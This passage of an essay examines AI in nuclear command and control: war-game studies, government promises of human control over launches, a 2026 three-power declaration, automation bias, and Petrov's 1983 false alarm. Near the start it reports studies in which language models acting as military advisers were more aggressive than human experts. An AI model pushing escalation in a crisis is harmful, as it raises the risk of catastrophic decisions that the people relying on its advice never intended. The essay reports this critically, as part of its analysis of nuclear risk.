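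Payne's games also can't show that people would have been more careful, because no people played. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. The models in that study are now old, and the three Payne tested are no longer their makers' newest. He also warns that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with much statistical confidence. The results are a good reason to test any model that gives military advice, especially under time pressure, but a poor guide to what current models would do.

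### What governments have promised

The United States and China made the clearest promise at a summit in Peru in November 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary made the same point. It was the first such statement between the two countries, but it didn't define human control or provide any way to check it. Schwartz and Horowitz list France and Britain among the countries that have made similar commitments, but not Russia, whose Soviet predecessor built Perimeter.

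The UN General Assembly addressed the risks of AI in nuclear command and control in resolution 80/23, which it adopted in 2025. The resolution isn't binding, and the United States and Russia, whose practice matters most because they own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it. The United States had endorsed human control the year before, so its vote doesn't mean it supports automatic launch.

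Russia had another chance to join the promise on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen. In a joint declaration, they affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI or human control of launches. Its other three points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The Greek news site Newsbomb published the full text in *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026). The Romanian version, in Gândul's *Summitul istoric SUA–Rusia–China s-a încheiat cu o declarație comună în patru puncte* (2026), has the same four points.

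The declaration contains no pledge of closer cooperation on AI, although Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* lists AI among the subjects on which the leaders made such a pledge. Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin told reporters that the declaration would not force anybody to comply.

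The leaders set no date for the promised dialogue, but it could still cover automation. They have few other agreements to build on. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Outsiders can't easily check a promise about software, which is also a problem for the CCW talks on autonomous weapons. But a promise of human control could still discourage the kind of threat that Schwartz and Horowitz studied, because a leader who wants to frighten an enemy with an automatic system has to announce it, and would then be breaking the promise in public. A system intended only to avenge dead leaders is easier to hide, though it deters nobody while it stays secret.

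### Minutes to decide

A government could keep all these promises and still leave its leader with almost no real choice. In 1983 NATO was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets within ten minutes. If software takes part of that time to sort the sensor data and officers take more to reach the leader, he may have only a few minutes to accept or reject a conclusion he can't check.

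Petrov could disagree with the computers because he could compare them with his own idea of what an attack would look like and with a radar system separate from the satellites. He also knew that his system was new. A modern warning system might combine satellite images, radar and intelligence into a single assessment with a single confidence figure. An officer who sees only that figure can't notice that the radar shows nothing. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that automation bias could lead the next person in Petrov's position to trust the machine.

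Some researchers think that AI could detect attacks sooner and raise fewer false alarms, which would give leaders more time and fewer occasions to make a mistake. Whether this lowers the risk of an accidental launch depends on how people respond to the system. The earlier calculation assumed a 10 per cent yearly chance of a serious false alarm and a 5 per cent chance that officers would wrongly confirm it, so the yearly chance of an accidental launch was 0.5 per cent. Suppose that AI cuts serious false alarms to 4 per cent a year, but officers trust the system so much that they wrongly confirm a quarter of them. The yearly chance of an accidental launch doubles to 1 per cent, and the chance over 50 years rises from 22 to about 40 per cent. In this example, AI lowers the risk only if officers wrongly confirm fewer than one in eight of its false alarms.

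Governments could make human control more than a formality by giving the people who decide clearer evidence and more time. They could show officers the evidence from each kind of sensor separately, and refuse to launch unless two independent kinds agree. They could also stop planning to launch on warning. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait until it knows whether the missiles are real, and its leader would then have hours to decide how to respond. Waiting is harder for a country that expects to lose most of its weapons or its leaders in the first attack, and such a country has the most reason to want a system like Perimeter.

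Officers also need to be able to reject a warning without harming their careers. Petrov's superiors praised him at first and promised him a reward, but he never got one. By his account, they reprimanded him for not recording the incident in the military diary, and they couldn't reward him without punishing the people responsible for the warning system.
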